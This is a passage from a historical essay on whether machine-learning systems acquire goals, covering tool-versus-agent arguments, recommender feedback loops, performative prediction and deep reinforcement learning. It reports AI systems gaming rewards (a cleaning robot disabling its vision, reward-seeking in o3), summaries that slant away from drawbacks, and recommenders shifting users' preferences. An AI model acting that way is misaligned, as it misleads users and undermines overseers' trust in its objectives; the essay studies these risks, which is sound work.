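*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a 2016 essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, took up the problem. It credits Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, with the point that a summary might omit the one drawback people would care about, or put it in the most attractive light. This could happen without any intention to deceive. It would get worse if designers tried to improve the summaries by rewarding those that users accepted. They would then be training the program on how its words affect people, and changing those effects would change the program, just as changing the battery changes the robot.

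### Why tools might not stay tools

Even if tools are safe, people may not be content with them. Eray Ozkural, another of Kruel's interviewees, thought they would be, writing that "artificial persons simply aren't needed". He asked who would want a bartender that could solve problems in general relativity while cleaning glasses. A reader replied that always keeping a human in the loop is too slow.

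Branwen turned that reply into a general argument. If human review takes up a fraction $h$ of the time needed for each decision, a faster machine can speed up the whole process by a factor of at most $1/h$. If a person accounts for half of the delay in a high-frequency trading system, the system can become at most twice as fast, while a rival who removes the person can exceed that limit. The person may not be improving the decisions either. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, the humans at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch tactical errors. Later they chose among the program's suggestions, and by around 2007 human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games.

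*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* also argues that agents will be better at learning. Suppose a classifier has to find the point between 0 and 1 where the right answer switches from "no" to "yes". Locating it to within a thousandth takes on the order of a thousand randomly chosen examples. A learner that picks its own examples can ask about the midpoint, discard the half that can't contain the switch, and repeat. Ten questions are enough, because $2^{10}$ is 1,024. Branwen found similar gains throughout machine learning, from choosing training data to deciding which part of an image to process in detail.

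I.i.d. sampling prevents a learner from choosing its examples, which is a real drawback of the fitted-function set-up. But Branwen uses "action" very broadly. A program that keeps halving an interval selects its own data, and it can do so without favouring any outcome beyond the interval. The gains from choosing examples are a reason to expect systems that make choices, but not necessarily systems with aims for the outside world. The economic argument gives a stronger reason to expect such aims, because customers pay for effects in the world. Branwen's example is that people really want to reach their destination rather than get good advice about the route.

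Branwen also offers a short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, because it can act as a tool by choosing to do nothing except answer questions. Branwen acknowledges that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. Such learning can require a lot of data. In the bicycle simulations, the program needed records of a thousand falls just to learn to stay upright.

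### Loosemore's objection

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher whom Kruel had also interviewed, complained in *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?* that the risk arguments all ultimately depended on the bad assumption that reinforcement learning would control the whole of a superintelligent mind.

Loosemore's evidence came from arguments he had taken part in. Omohundro's machine seeks power because power helps it achieve its other goals. Loosemore answered that a programmer could add a higher goal that limits how far the machine may pursue such means. He reported that whenever he said this, the other side changed the scenario to one where the machine had acquired its goals through reinforcement learning, so no programmer was in a position to add a higher goal.

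One reader objected that the fix was harder than it sounded because a programmer can't just write "power" into a program. If you tell a chess program to limit its power, it isn't clear whether using the queen or taking pieces would count as too much. That objection seems right, and the bicycle that rode in circles is a small example of how hard it can be to put an intention into a formula. But Loosemore had identified something important. The argument about functions fails only for systems shaped by the consequences of their actions, so anyone who predicts dangerous aims should say where those consequences enter the system's design or training.

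Loosemore then argued that nobody would ever build such a system, because the computing power needed for reinforcement learning grows exponentially with the difficulty of the task. By his estimate, balancing a stick takes a hobbyist's circuit board, flying a model helicopter takes a PC, and playing Go or Atari games takes tens of thousands of processor cores. An artificial rat would need more than all the processing power on the planet, and cooking a meal would need all the computing power in the local galactic cluster. He pointed out that entrants in a 2008 reinforcement learning competition drove a simulated car up a hill, played Tetris and hovered a helicopter, and said that little had changed since.

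He thought this followed from the nature of reinforcement learning, which he understood in terms of 1930s behaviourist psychology, where a rat presses a lever at random, food arrives, and a single connection gets stronger. The same reader replied that the field had moved on. In its simplest form, a modern system predicts future reward by any method and then takes the action with the highest prediction. Ernst and colleagues had built such a system using decision trees to make the predictions, and a better predictor gives a better agent. Loosemore's forecast turned out to be wrong. OpenAI has since used reinforcement learning to train general-purpose language models, including o3, in which Højmark and colleagues found signs of reward-seeking.

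Like Kruel, Loosemore was not inclined to call the idea of machine goals confused. He proposed fixing a badly behaved machine by giving it another goal.

### Experts on reward who were not worried

If the fitted-function view had been the main reason people dismissed machine goals, reinforcement learning researchers, who worked with agents every day, should have been more worried than their colleagues.

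In *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*, Littman described reinforcement learning as "understanding the algorithms behind motivated behavior" and called it a key technology for human-level AI. He put a 10% chance on human-level AI by 2050 and a 50% chance by 2062. But he gave the probability of extinction from badly made AI as "epsilon", the mathematician's word for a number as small as you like. He didn't think a machine could make itself vastly more intelligent by examining its own workings, because intelligence, he said, requires trying things in the world and seeing what happens.

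Littman made the same argument in public, about how fast a machine could improve. *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science* (Polhemus, 2015) describes an article in which Littman tested the idea of runaway intelligence against the limits of computer hardware and against NP-completeness, a property of problems for which nobody knows a fast method that always works. Later that year he said that predictions of computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us" weren't realistic (Polhemus, 2015, *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI*). He may well have been right about computers waking up, but Omohundro's argument doesn't require them to, since a system can pick outcomes reliably without being conscious.

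In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, about how to infer from an agent's behaviour the reward it seems to be pursuing. They looked for a reward function that would make the observed behaviour optimal, and found that there are always too many. If every reward is zero, for example, all policies are equally good, so any behaviour is optimal. The can-collecting robot's policy is optimal for its actual rewards, for those rewards doubled, and for rewards of zero. Ng and Russell therefore added criteria for choosing among the candidates.

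Karnofsky wrote that one could fit a utility function to the actions of Google Maps, "as to any set of actions", and took this as a reason to stop talking about what such a program wants. Ng and Russell had treated the ease of fitting such functions as a technical problem to work on.

In 2015 Ng compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Overpopulation on Mars is a meaningful worry but a very early one, so the comparison is about timing.

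Russell drew the opposite conclusion. In January 2015 he drafted an open letter calling for research to keep increasingly capable systems "robust and beneficial", according to Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015). Knowing about agents evidently didn't settle the matter, since he and Ng had worked together on the theorem about shaping rewards. They shared much of the relevant mathematics and had thought about the same ways for a reward to go wrong. They seem to have differed more about how soon such failures would matter. GiveWell's notes of a conversation with Russell (2014) record that significant advances were increasingly likely, and that a company could gain billions of dollars from marginal improvements. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind who also worked on reinforcement learning, ranked AI as the greatest existential risk.

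### Weak systems, old promises and embarrassment

The weakness of existing systems explains much of the dismissal. David Krueger, an AI researcher who later became a prominent voice on extinction risk, recalls in *Facing AI Extinction* (2023) that before deep learning took off in 2012, he didn't expect human-level AI in his lifetime. Better systems apparently changed his mind, as we'd expect if his earlier view had been based on weak ones.

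But the belief that human-level AI was far off can't be the whole explanation. Among the 20 of Kruel's respondents who answered in full, AI Impacts reports median dates of 2025 for a 10% chance of human-level AI and 2035 for a 50% chance. Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do about 80% of human jobs by 2050. He thought it 90% likely that such machines would improve themselves to massively superhuman levels within five years. Distance therefore doesn't explain why he put the chance of extinction this century at only 0.01%. He also wanted work on safety to start immediately and grow as AGI got closer.

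Some sceptics held their position as the systems improved. In 2023 Ng's newsletter carried a letter titled *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!*

The memory of AI's broken promises is harder to separate from the weakness of its systems, because each made the other more convincing. Plaisted told Kruel that human-level intelligence always seems to arrive later than people expect. Uther repeatedly mentioned how hard AI is. A researcher who had watched the expert-systems boom collapse had good reason, unrelated to the function-fitting view, to distrust a forecast of superintelligence.

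Michael Jordan of Berkeley, a leading figure in statistical machine learning, took a statistical view of the field that left room for choosing actions and so did not by itself rule out machine goals. Notes on his answers in velvel (2014), *Michael Jordan 2014 Reddit*, equate machine learning with both statistical inference and decision-making. They also record a point he liked to make, that machine learning researchers had often discovered that their ideas had a long earlier history in statistics. In the interview that became IEEE Spectrum's *Machine-Learning Maestro Michael Jordan on the Delusions of Big Data*, he warned mainly about hype, and he then protested that the magazine had made him sound too hostile. A mailing-list message in Domagoj (2014), *Thoughts on big data from Michael Jordan*, passes on his reply that big data was a "transformative topic". According to a blogger's summary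 in *Thoughts regarding Michael Jordan* (2014), he called discussions of the singularity, the supposed point at which machine intelligence rapidly outgrows ours, philosophical, which places them outside the science without making them meaningless.

Jordan's views haven't changed much since. Machine Learning Street Talk's podcast *Intelligence is collective, not artificial* (2026) introduces him as somebody who has never thought of himself as an AI researcher, and he still objects to the field's focus on superintelligence. He objects even now that systems are very capable, so the weakness of earlier systems was probably never his only reason.

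The same blogger mentioned meeting many AI and machine learning people who thought the singularity enthusiasts were "just crackpots", and conceded that a fair number of the enthusiasts were. Even a friendly remark could show some embarrassment. Tallinn told Karnofsky, in the exchange that GiveWell posted, that a Google developer had urged a conference audience to listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". Littman said that after every robot demonstration somebody asked him whether this was the first step towards Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, and that the question ended all useful discussion. Researchers who often hear that question may well mistake a more careful one for it.

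Concern for reputation would explain why people spoke so dismissively in public, whatever they thought a model was. This is difficult to test, because researchers seldom say they're protecting their reputations. Russell's letter is some evidence for it. He had co-written the standard AI textbook, so nobody could easily call him a crackpot, and the letter called for systems that "must do what we want them to do". Thousands of people had signed it by April 2015. But AI had also improved a good deal since Kruel sent out his first emails, and it's impossible to tell from the signatures how many people had changed their minds and how many had only been waiting for somebody respectable to go first.

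## Predictors that change what they predict, 2009 to 2021

While researchers argued about the goals of future machines, large websites were using click predictors to choose what visitors saw. A click predictor estimates the probability that a given person will click on a given item. Training one is ordinary supervised learning, in which the input describes the person and the item, and the label is 1 for a click and 0 for no click.

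The predictor becomes a decision rule once the website shows whichever item has the highest estimate. The website can record whether the person clicked on that item, but not whether they would have clicked on another. When engineers retrain the same regression on these records, its earlier estimates have helped select the data, so the i.i.d. assumption no longer holds.

Suppose a website has shown article X 10,000 times, with a 5% click rate, and article Y 100 times, with a 4% click rate. If it always shows the article with the higher rate, it will keep showing X and never find out whether Y's lower rate was due to chance.

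### Choosing the news at Yahoo

Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, worked on this problem for Yahoo's front page, where editors maintained a changing pool of articles and one article at a time got the most prominent spot. They treated the choice as a contextual bandit, a simple kind of reinforcement learning problem. In each round the system receives some information about the visitor, picks an article, and gets a reward of 1 if the visitor clicks. (The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler has to try several machines to learn which pays best.)

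Their method, LinUCB, fits a separate linear regression for each article $a$, using six numbers $x$ that describe the visitor. It then shows the article with the highest value of

$$\hat\theta_a^\top x + \alpha\sqrt{x^\top A_a^{-1} x}$$

The first term is the predicted click rate. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which is large when the system has rarely shown the article to similar visitors. The constant $\alpha$ scales the bonus.

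A simpler version, also tested, ignores the visitor and adds a bonus of $\alpha/\sqrt{n}$ to each article's click rate, where $n$ is the number of times the article has been shown. With $\alpha = 0.2$, article X scores 0.05 + 0.002 = 0.052 and article Y scores 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06, so the website shows Y. Y's bonus shrinks each time it is shown, so if its click rate stays low, the website goes back to showing X.

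Li and colleagues tested LinUCB on records from May 2009, when Yahoo had shown randomly chosen articles to a random sample of visitors, rather than on live visitors. They replayed the records and counted a result, and let LinUCB learn from it, only when LinUCB picked the article the visitor had seen. On a week's data, about 36 million events, LinUCB's click rate was 12.5% higher than that of a standard bandit method that used no information about visitors. LinUCB even beat the best choice anyone could have made with hindsight but without that information.

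The researchers knew that their system was choosing actions, but they assumed that visits were independent. Under that assumption, an article could earn a click but couldn't affect what the reader would like next week. The replay couldn't have detected such an effect, because a visitor's later clicks came after the random articles Yahoo had shown, not the ones LinUCB would have picked. At the end of the paper, Li and colleagues noted that users' interests change over time and suggested taking this into account, but they didn't discuss whether the recommendations might cause the change.

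### Two articles and one reader

A small example shows what this assumption leaves out. A new reader clicks on article A with probability 0.5 and on article B with probability 0.4. A leaves the reader unchanged, but after B, the reader clicks with probability 0.8 on whatever the website shows from then on.

A one-step predictor shows A, because 0.5 is more than 0.4. A planner with a discount rate of 0.9 adds up the expected clicks over all later visits:

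$$\text{always A:} \quad \frac{0.5}{1-0.9} = 5 \qquad\qquad \text{B first:} \quad 0.4 + \frac{0.9 \times 0.8}{1-0.9} = 7.6$$

The planner therefore shows B. It doesn't need to give future outcomes much weight, since B scores higher at any discount rate above 0.25. Fitted Q-iteration could learn to show B from records that followed the same readers over time, even though each pass is a regression. The important difference is that the planner's objective includes what happens to the reader after the first click.

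The calculation doesn't measure whether B is good for the reader. B might introduce somebody to a subject they come to love, or make them anxious enough to keep checking the news, and the planner assigns both changes the same value.

Now suppose new readers click on B with probability 0.6 instead of 0.4. The one-step predictor then also shows B, and its readers change just as the planner's do. An outsider who saw only the recommendations and the changed readers couldn't tell the two systems apart.

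The one-step predictor and the planner make different choices if B's lasting effect is different. Suppose B bores readers, so that they later click with probability 0.1. The predictor still shows B to new readers, because 0.6 is more than 0.5. The planner now values B at 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5 and switches to A. So the planner, unlike the predictor, had been showing B partly because of its effect on readers. The same test distinguished the can-collecting robot from the cheque reader.

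This is why a harmful feedback loop isn't by itself evidence of agency. The one-step predictor could make millions of readers anxious without selecting anything for that effect. The harm would be just as real, but the remedy might be different, because the predictor has no incentive to change readers that its designers could remove.

### Ads that change the audience

These effects were hard to ignore in search advertising because they cost money. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) studied the system that placed ads on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The system ranked ads by multiplying an advertiser's bid by the estimated probability of a click. An ad with a $2 bid and a 5% click estimate scored 10 cents, so it ranked above an ad with a $1 bid and an 8% estimate, which scored 8 cents. Ads also had to score above a minimum to appear among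 the main search results.

A change in the click model therefore changed which ads people saw, what advertisers paid, and the data used to train the next model. It also affected whether users came back and how much advertisers later bid. The paper opens with the observation that machine learning systems in the real world are "never without a purpose". The purpose it describes is that of the people who run them, who want revenue now without driving users away.

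One of its examples shows how a more accurate predictor could make the system worse. The researchers compared how often users clicked on the second ad on 2,000 pages where the top ad had a low estimated click rate and 2,000 where it had a high one.

| Estimated click rate of the top ad | Clicks on second ad, all pages | Second ad's own estimate low | Second ad's own estimate high |
|---|---|---|---|
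| Below 15% | 6.2% | 5.1% | 18.1% |
| 15% or more | 7.5% | 4.8% | 15.6% |

In each of the last two columns, the second ad does worse below a popular top ad, although it seems to do better over all pages. This is probably because people searching for something to buy click more on every ad, while a popular top ad draws some clicks away from the one below.

A new click model that took the top ad into account would probably be more accurate. It would also lower the estimates for many second ads, pushing some into the sidebar, where fewer people notice them. Bottou and colleagues expected a net loss of clicks and money, though they warned that other hidden causes might reverse this conclusion.

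They treated each page as a separate trial, under what they called the isolation assumption. They wrote that this assumption is "only true up to a point" and recommended checking it with other measurements, such as human ratings of the ads' relevance. They could model all the pages one user saw in a thirty-minute session, but not several weeks of pages, which is about how long small annoyances take to have a measurable effect. They explained how their problem could be turned into a reinforcement learning problem, but preferred causal models because these kept more of the system's known structure.

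Google measured the slow effects directly. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe research on "ads blindness" and "sightedness", changes in how likely users are to interact with ads. The paper they summarise, *Focus on the Long-Term*, found that these changes depended on the quality of the ads users had already seen or clicked on. According to a blog post named after it, *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), showing more ads raised revenue at first but lowered it in the long run, and Google halved the advertising on mobile devices because of this work.

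This is close to the two-article example, with fewer ads in the role of article B. But at Google, people did the planning by running long experiments, estimating how users would change, and then altering the system. The click predictor inside it could stay a one-step predictor. PPC Land's *Google research shows ad auction model shift* reports that Google researchers have since written the problem in the form a planner would need, with the user's click rate as a state that the ads change.

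### Why engineers kept using supervised learning

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, described feedback loops as a maintenance problem. In a direct loop, a model influences which data it is later trained on. The paper called bandit methods the "theoretically correct" solution, but said engineers commonly used standard supervised methods because bandit methods don't necessarily cope with the huge number of possible actions in real systems. Engineers could reduce the problem by choosing some items at random, or by protecting part of the data from the model's influence.

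Sculley and colleagues worried more about hidden loops. One system might choose which products to show on a page while another chooses the reviews. If engineers improve the product system, people click differently on the reviews, and the review system learns from those clicks. Hidden loops can also connect systems at different companies. For example, two investment firms' stock-market models can affect each other through the prices at which they trade. These loops are hardest to notice when they work slowly, as they may when engineers seldom update the models.

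This is fairly strong evidence against the delay claim, at least for these companies. Their engineers knew that the i.i.d. assumption was false, wrote about the consequences, and gave practical reasons for using supervised methods anyway. But these engineers were among the best informed in the industry, and Sculley and colleagues wrote their paper to raise awareness of such problems, which suggests that many others had not thought about them. The problem those others had missed was mostly a feedback loop, and the paper gives no evidence that the systems were selecting outputs for their long-term effects.

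### Performative prediction

The theory came later. When Perdomo and colleagues complained in 2020 that supervised learning had neglected predictions that influence their own targets, they also gave the problem a mathematical form. They call such predictions performative. In the usual theory, examples $Z$ come from a fixed distribution. Here they come from a distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ that depends on the parameters $\theta$ of the model in use. The expected loss of a model on the data that it brings about is its performative risk:

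$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\left[\text{loss}(Z; \theta)\right]$$

A model is performatively stable if it is the best possible model for the data that it brings about:

$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\left[\text{loss}(Z; \theta)\right]$$

Retraining a stable model on new data gives the same model back.

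One of their examples is a bank that charges higher interest to borrowers it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default. Another is a biased coin whose bias depends on the prediction. We can combine the two. Let $X$ be 1 for borrowers who look risky and −1 for those who look safe. The bank predicts a default rate of $0.5 + \theta X$, so $\theta$ measures how sharply it separates the groups. The true rate is $0.5 + 0.2X + 0.2\theta X$, where the last term is the effect of the interest rates. (Default rates this high would ruin a real bank, but they keep the arithmetic simple.)

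If the bank starts by treating everyone alike, $\theta$ is 0 and 70% of risky borrowers default. The bank fits its model to these outcomes, gets $\theta = 0.2$, and raises risky borrowers' interest rates. Now 74% of them default. Retraining gives 0.24, then 0.248, and $\theta$ eventually settles at 0.25. At that point the bank predicts that 75% of risky borrowers will default, and 75% do. The model is stable, and an auditor who compared its predictions with the outcomes would find nothing wrong.

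The model with the lowest performative risk is $\theta = 1/3$, not the stable model. It predicts that 83.3% of risky borrowers will default, when 76.7% actually do. Its predicted default rate for each group is further from the actual rate, yet its expected squared loss is 0.1833, compared with 0.1875 for the stable model. By exaggerating the difference between the groups, the bank pushes their default rates further apart, which makes individual outcomes easier to predict.

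Retraining never finds this model, because each round treats the latest data as fixed and doesn't compare models by their effects on borrowers. A procedure that minimised performative risk would make that comparison, and here it would lower its loss by causing more defaults among risky borrowers. In both cases the loss measures only prediction error, so training a system solely for accuracy doesn't guarantee that the training will ignore the system's effects on people.

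Retraining doesn't always converge. The standard condition for convergence, given in the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), is that a small change in the model must not change the data too much. Specifically, if the loss has curvature of at least $\gamma$ and smoothness $\beta$, retraining converges to a single stable point as long as the data's sensitivity to the model is below $\gamma/\beta$. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a newer stability result that holds however the model changes the data.

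Stability isn't always desirable. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that social events can always be predicted accurately and efficiently, regardless of how the predictions influence them, but also shows that such predictions are often undesirable. Whether events can be predicted when the predictions influence them is an old question in the social sciences, and Robert Merton and Herbert Simon both wrote about it in the 20th century.

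Perdomo and colleagues noted that any problem of this kind can be turned into a reinforcement learning or bandit problem. They chose not to because the more general description would lose the features that made the problem interesting and possible to analyse.

### When training rewards a learner for changing its inputs

If changing people can reduce prediction error, it matters which training procedures lead a learner to do it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this on very small problems in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They say that an incentive is present when some behaviour would improve a learner's performance, and hidden when the training procedure would still not lead the learner to that behaviour.

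In one test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the intended answer is 0 for each. But whenever it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is exactly 0 in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, a learner that always predicts 0 for both has an average total squared error of 2. A learner that always predicts 0 for the first and just over 0.5 for the second has a total of about 1.25, because its error rises by about 0.25 on the second number but falls to zero on the first.

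Ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts predictions to reduce the current round's error, learned the intended answer and passed the test. The researchers then added population-based training, a common tuning method that runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often failed the test. A learner that happened to predict above 0.5 got an easier problem, so its error fell and the procedure copied it. This happened without any change to the loss, and no single learner had to plan.

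In another test, a learner played a game against its own previous move. Defecting always earned 0.5 more than cooperating in the current round but lowered the next round's reward by 1. The researchers set the discount rate to 0, so a learner that maximized only the current reward should have defected every time. Population-based training again led to cooperation.

Q-learning, a close relative of fitted Q-iteration, also failed in three of five runs, even without a population, cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time in those runs. The learner usually repeated its last move, which skewed its reward estimates. Most of its recorded cooperation followed cooperation and earned 0, while most of its defection followed defection and earned −0.5, so cooperating looked about as good as defecting. Setting the discount rate to 0 was therefore not enough to make a learner behave as if the future didn't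 matter.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender in which showing an article increases a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who dislike what they see visit less often. Population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy faster, but it also sped up changes in readers' interests and in the mix of readers. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. The extra change appeared only in learners that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weak systems may give little warning.

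The researchers tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step so that any benefit from a change it makes goes to another learner. This worked well in the two small tests, but not in the news recommender.

These experiments come closest to supporting the delay claim. An engineer could reasonably conclude from the prediction loss and gradient descent that the system was only a predictor, even though the surrounding procedure was selecting predictions for their effects. Something similar could happen outside the laboratory. Bottou and colleagues described how a company splits its users into groups, runs a different version of its system on each for a couple of months, and keeps the version that performs best. If one version makes its own users easier to please, that counts toward its measured performance. But the experiments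 used toy environments designed to let learners gain in this way, so they don't show how often real systems do.

### What real platforms have shown

Some companies have moved from one-step prediction towards planning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists results that Chen and colleagues reported in 2019 from live experiments with a reinforcement learning recommender on YouTube. Older versions of the system had chosen the videos in the training data. A standard correction for this raised the number of videos viewed by 0.53%, with no significant change in viewing time. A modified correction, for a system that recommends several videos at once, raised viewing time by 0.85%, while the number of videos viewed fell by 0.16%. In more recent work, *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, Matveev, Makeev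 and colleagues (2026) optimise recommendations over a whole session.

We can't tell from a rise in viewing time whether a recommender changed what people like or just got better at finding it. Researchers have shown recommenders changing preferences only in simulations. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), standard Q-learning learned to recommend media that shifted simulated users' preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) tested a remedy, also on simulated users. The remedy estimates how preferences would develop under random recommendations and penalises the system for moving them away from that baseline. This kept preferences closer to the baseline, but a real platform would first have to estimate how its users' preferences change.

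A 2023 experiment on X gives better evidence that feeds can change real people. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic one became more conservative on several current issues. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their party allegiance and their hostility towards the other party did not measurably change.

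Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, although that part of the experiment had about three times as many participants. According to the researchers, the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. This would also help explain why a large study of Facebook and Instagram in 2020 found no effect on political attitudes when it replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. Studies have found little evidence that YouTube or Google's search engine traps people in filter bubbles.

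The X experiment shows a lasting change in people, like the one article B produces, but it can't show why the algorithm promoted those posts. An algorithm that promoted whatever people were likely to engage with that day could have had this effect, and so could one that planned months ahead. The company might also have chosen to favour such posts. To tell these explanations apart, somebody would need to know what the training rewarded and over what period, or test whether the recommendations would change if their lasting effects on users changed. X could run that test much more easily than outside researchers.

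### Action returns to a textbook

Teaching also began to change. Hardt and Recht developed their textbook from a graduate course they taught at Berkeley in 2019, 2020 and 2021. Hardt co-wrote *Performative Prediction* with Perdomo, who was a student instructor for the course. The early chapters deliberately follow a 1973 textbook on pattern classification, because Hardt and Recht think machine learning practice is still surprisingly similar to the pattern classification of the 1960s. But the book goes on to cover causal inference, sequential decisions and reinforcement learning.

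They write that predictions "only become useful when they are acted upon", and ask how anyone can anticipate an action's effect when actions influence the data. Much of their answer still relies on prediction. They emphasise fitting a model of the environment to data and then choosing actions as if the model were true. They say this approach is optimal or nearly so in a surprising number of cases.

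One graduate course is limited evidence about a whole field, but Hardt and Recht list their thorough coverage of sequential decisions among the ways their book departs from how machine learning "is commonly taught". If they were right, many students in 2021 were still learning to build predictors without learning much about what happens when someone acts on the predictions.

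## Deep reinforcement learning and tests for agency, 2013 to 2022

While most students were still learning to build predictors, researchers at DeepMind produced two game-playing systems that were hard not to describe as agents. Both also used a lot of ordinary regression.

### Atari and Go

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to play seven old video games, including Pong and Space Invaders. Its input was the last four screen images, reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and its output was an estimate of the return from each joystick action. Training minimised the squared error

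$$\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)\right)^2$$

The first two terms are the target from fitted Q-iteration, so each training step was again a small regression. The program usually took the action with the highest estimate.

The program kept playing as it learned, so its choices affected the data it learned from next. If moving left looked best, most new examples would come from the left side of the screen. Mnih and colleagues warned that such feedback loops could trap the network in poor play or make its estimates diverge. They stored the most recent million frames and trained on random samples from them, which mixed old behaviour with new and made the data more closely resemble independent draws from one source.

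The same network design and settings worked for every game. The program beat all earlier learning methods on six of the games and an expert human on three. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, calls getting from pixels to a policy a major achievement, though a few Atari games remained difficult.

Mnih and colleagues wrote that the agent's goal was to maximise future rewards, by which they meant the training objective. This objective differed from the game score because they counted every gain as 1 and every loss as −1 during training, so a 10-point target was worth as much as a 200-point one. They therefore rewarded the program for scoring often, although they wanted high scores, and they acknowledged that ignoring the size of rewards might hurt its play.

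The account of earlier work in "Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning" also helps explain why more than twenty years passed between Tesauro's backgammon program and the Atari program. Attempts to apply Tesauro's method to chess, Go and checkers were less successful, and many researchers concluded that it suited only backgammon, perhaps because the dice forced the program to explore. Others showed that Q-learning combined with a neural network could diverge, so most of the field turned to linear functions. These reasons for slow progress are technical, and none involves mistaking an agent for a predictor.

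AlphaGo began with plain supervised learning. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained a 13-layer network on 30 million positions from games between strong human players, until it could predict the human's move 57% of the time on positions they had held back. They then made a copy with the same structure and the same weights, and had it play against earlier versions of itself for a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The rules for changing the weights, $\sigma$ in the first network and $\rho$ in the copy, look almost identical:

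$$\text{predicting:} \;\; \Delta\sigma \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\sigma(a \mid s)}{\partial \sigma} \qquad\qquad \text{winning:} \;\; \Delta\rho \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\rho(a_t \mid s_t)}{\partial \rho} \, z_t$$

In the first rule, $a$ is the move a human played, so the change makes that move more likely. In the second, $a_t$ is the program's own move and $z_t$ is the result of the game, so the change makes moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. Silver and colleagues wrote that this pushed the network towards "the correct goal of winning games, rather than maximizing predictive accuracy". The retrained copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games.

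A separate network estimated who would win from a given position, and the researchers fitted it by regression. When they trained it on whole human games, it memorised results instead of learning to judge positions, with a mean squared error of 0.19 on the training data and 0.37 on the test data. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share a result, so they are far from independent. The researchers then generated 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play, and the training and test errors became 0.226 and 0.234. They were building an agent, and they fixed this overfitting with standard statistical reasoning about samples.

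During play, AlphaGo looked ahead, as Samuel's checkers program had, and scored positions with the value network and quick simulated games. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. The look-ahead worked better when the original network, which predicted human moves, suggested the candidate moves than when its stronger copy did, presumably because humans consider a wider variety of good moves. AlphaGo therefore used a predictor of human play to help it choose moves that would win.

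### What researchers said about goals afterwards

Both papers mention goals openly, but so did Randløv and Alstrøm in 1998 and the Cambridge lecturers in 2010. The clearer change was that mainstream researchers began to treat badly chosen goals as a general problem.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, began with recent progress in areas including video games and Go, then described five research problems to do with accidents. Its running example was an office cleaning robot that might knock over a vase "while pursuing its goals" because that was the quickest way to clean. If its reward depended on seeing no mess, the robot might disable its own vision. Amodei and colleagues argued that side effects are similar across many tasks, so it was worth looking for a general solution, whereas twenty years earlier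 such behaviour would have been treated as a bug in one robot's reward function.

They expected such problems to become more important as reinforcement learning improved and systems became more complex and autonomous. They suggested that the problems had received so little study because an agent may need to be quite sophisticated to exploit its reward in a dangerous way. That explanation relies on the weakness of earlier systems and doesn't mention how researchers described those systems.

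Their list mostly concerns differences between the designer's intent and the training objective. For cases where the objective is correct but the behaviour still goes wrong, they blamed poor data, a model that isn't expressive enough, or risky exploration. The list has no separate category for a system that learns an unintended aim despite a correct reward, as the CoinRun agent later did.

This is one paper by people who already cared about safety, so it can't show how far opinion moved in the rest of the field. They also avoided arguments about superintelligence, which they said could lead to needless speculation. Still, the paper links the concern about goals to the recent results more directly than anything in Kruel's interviews.

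### Function fitting as a criticism

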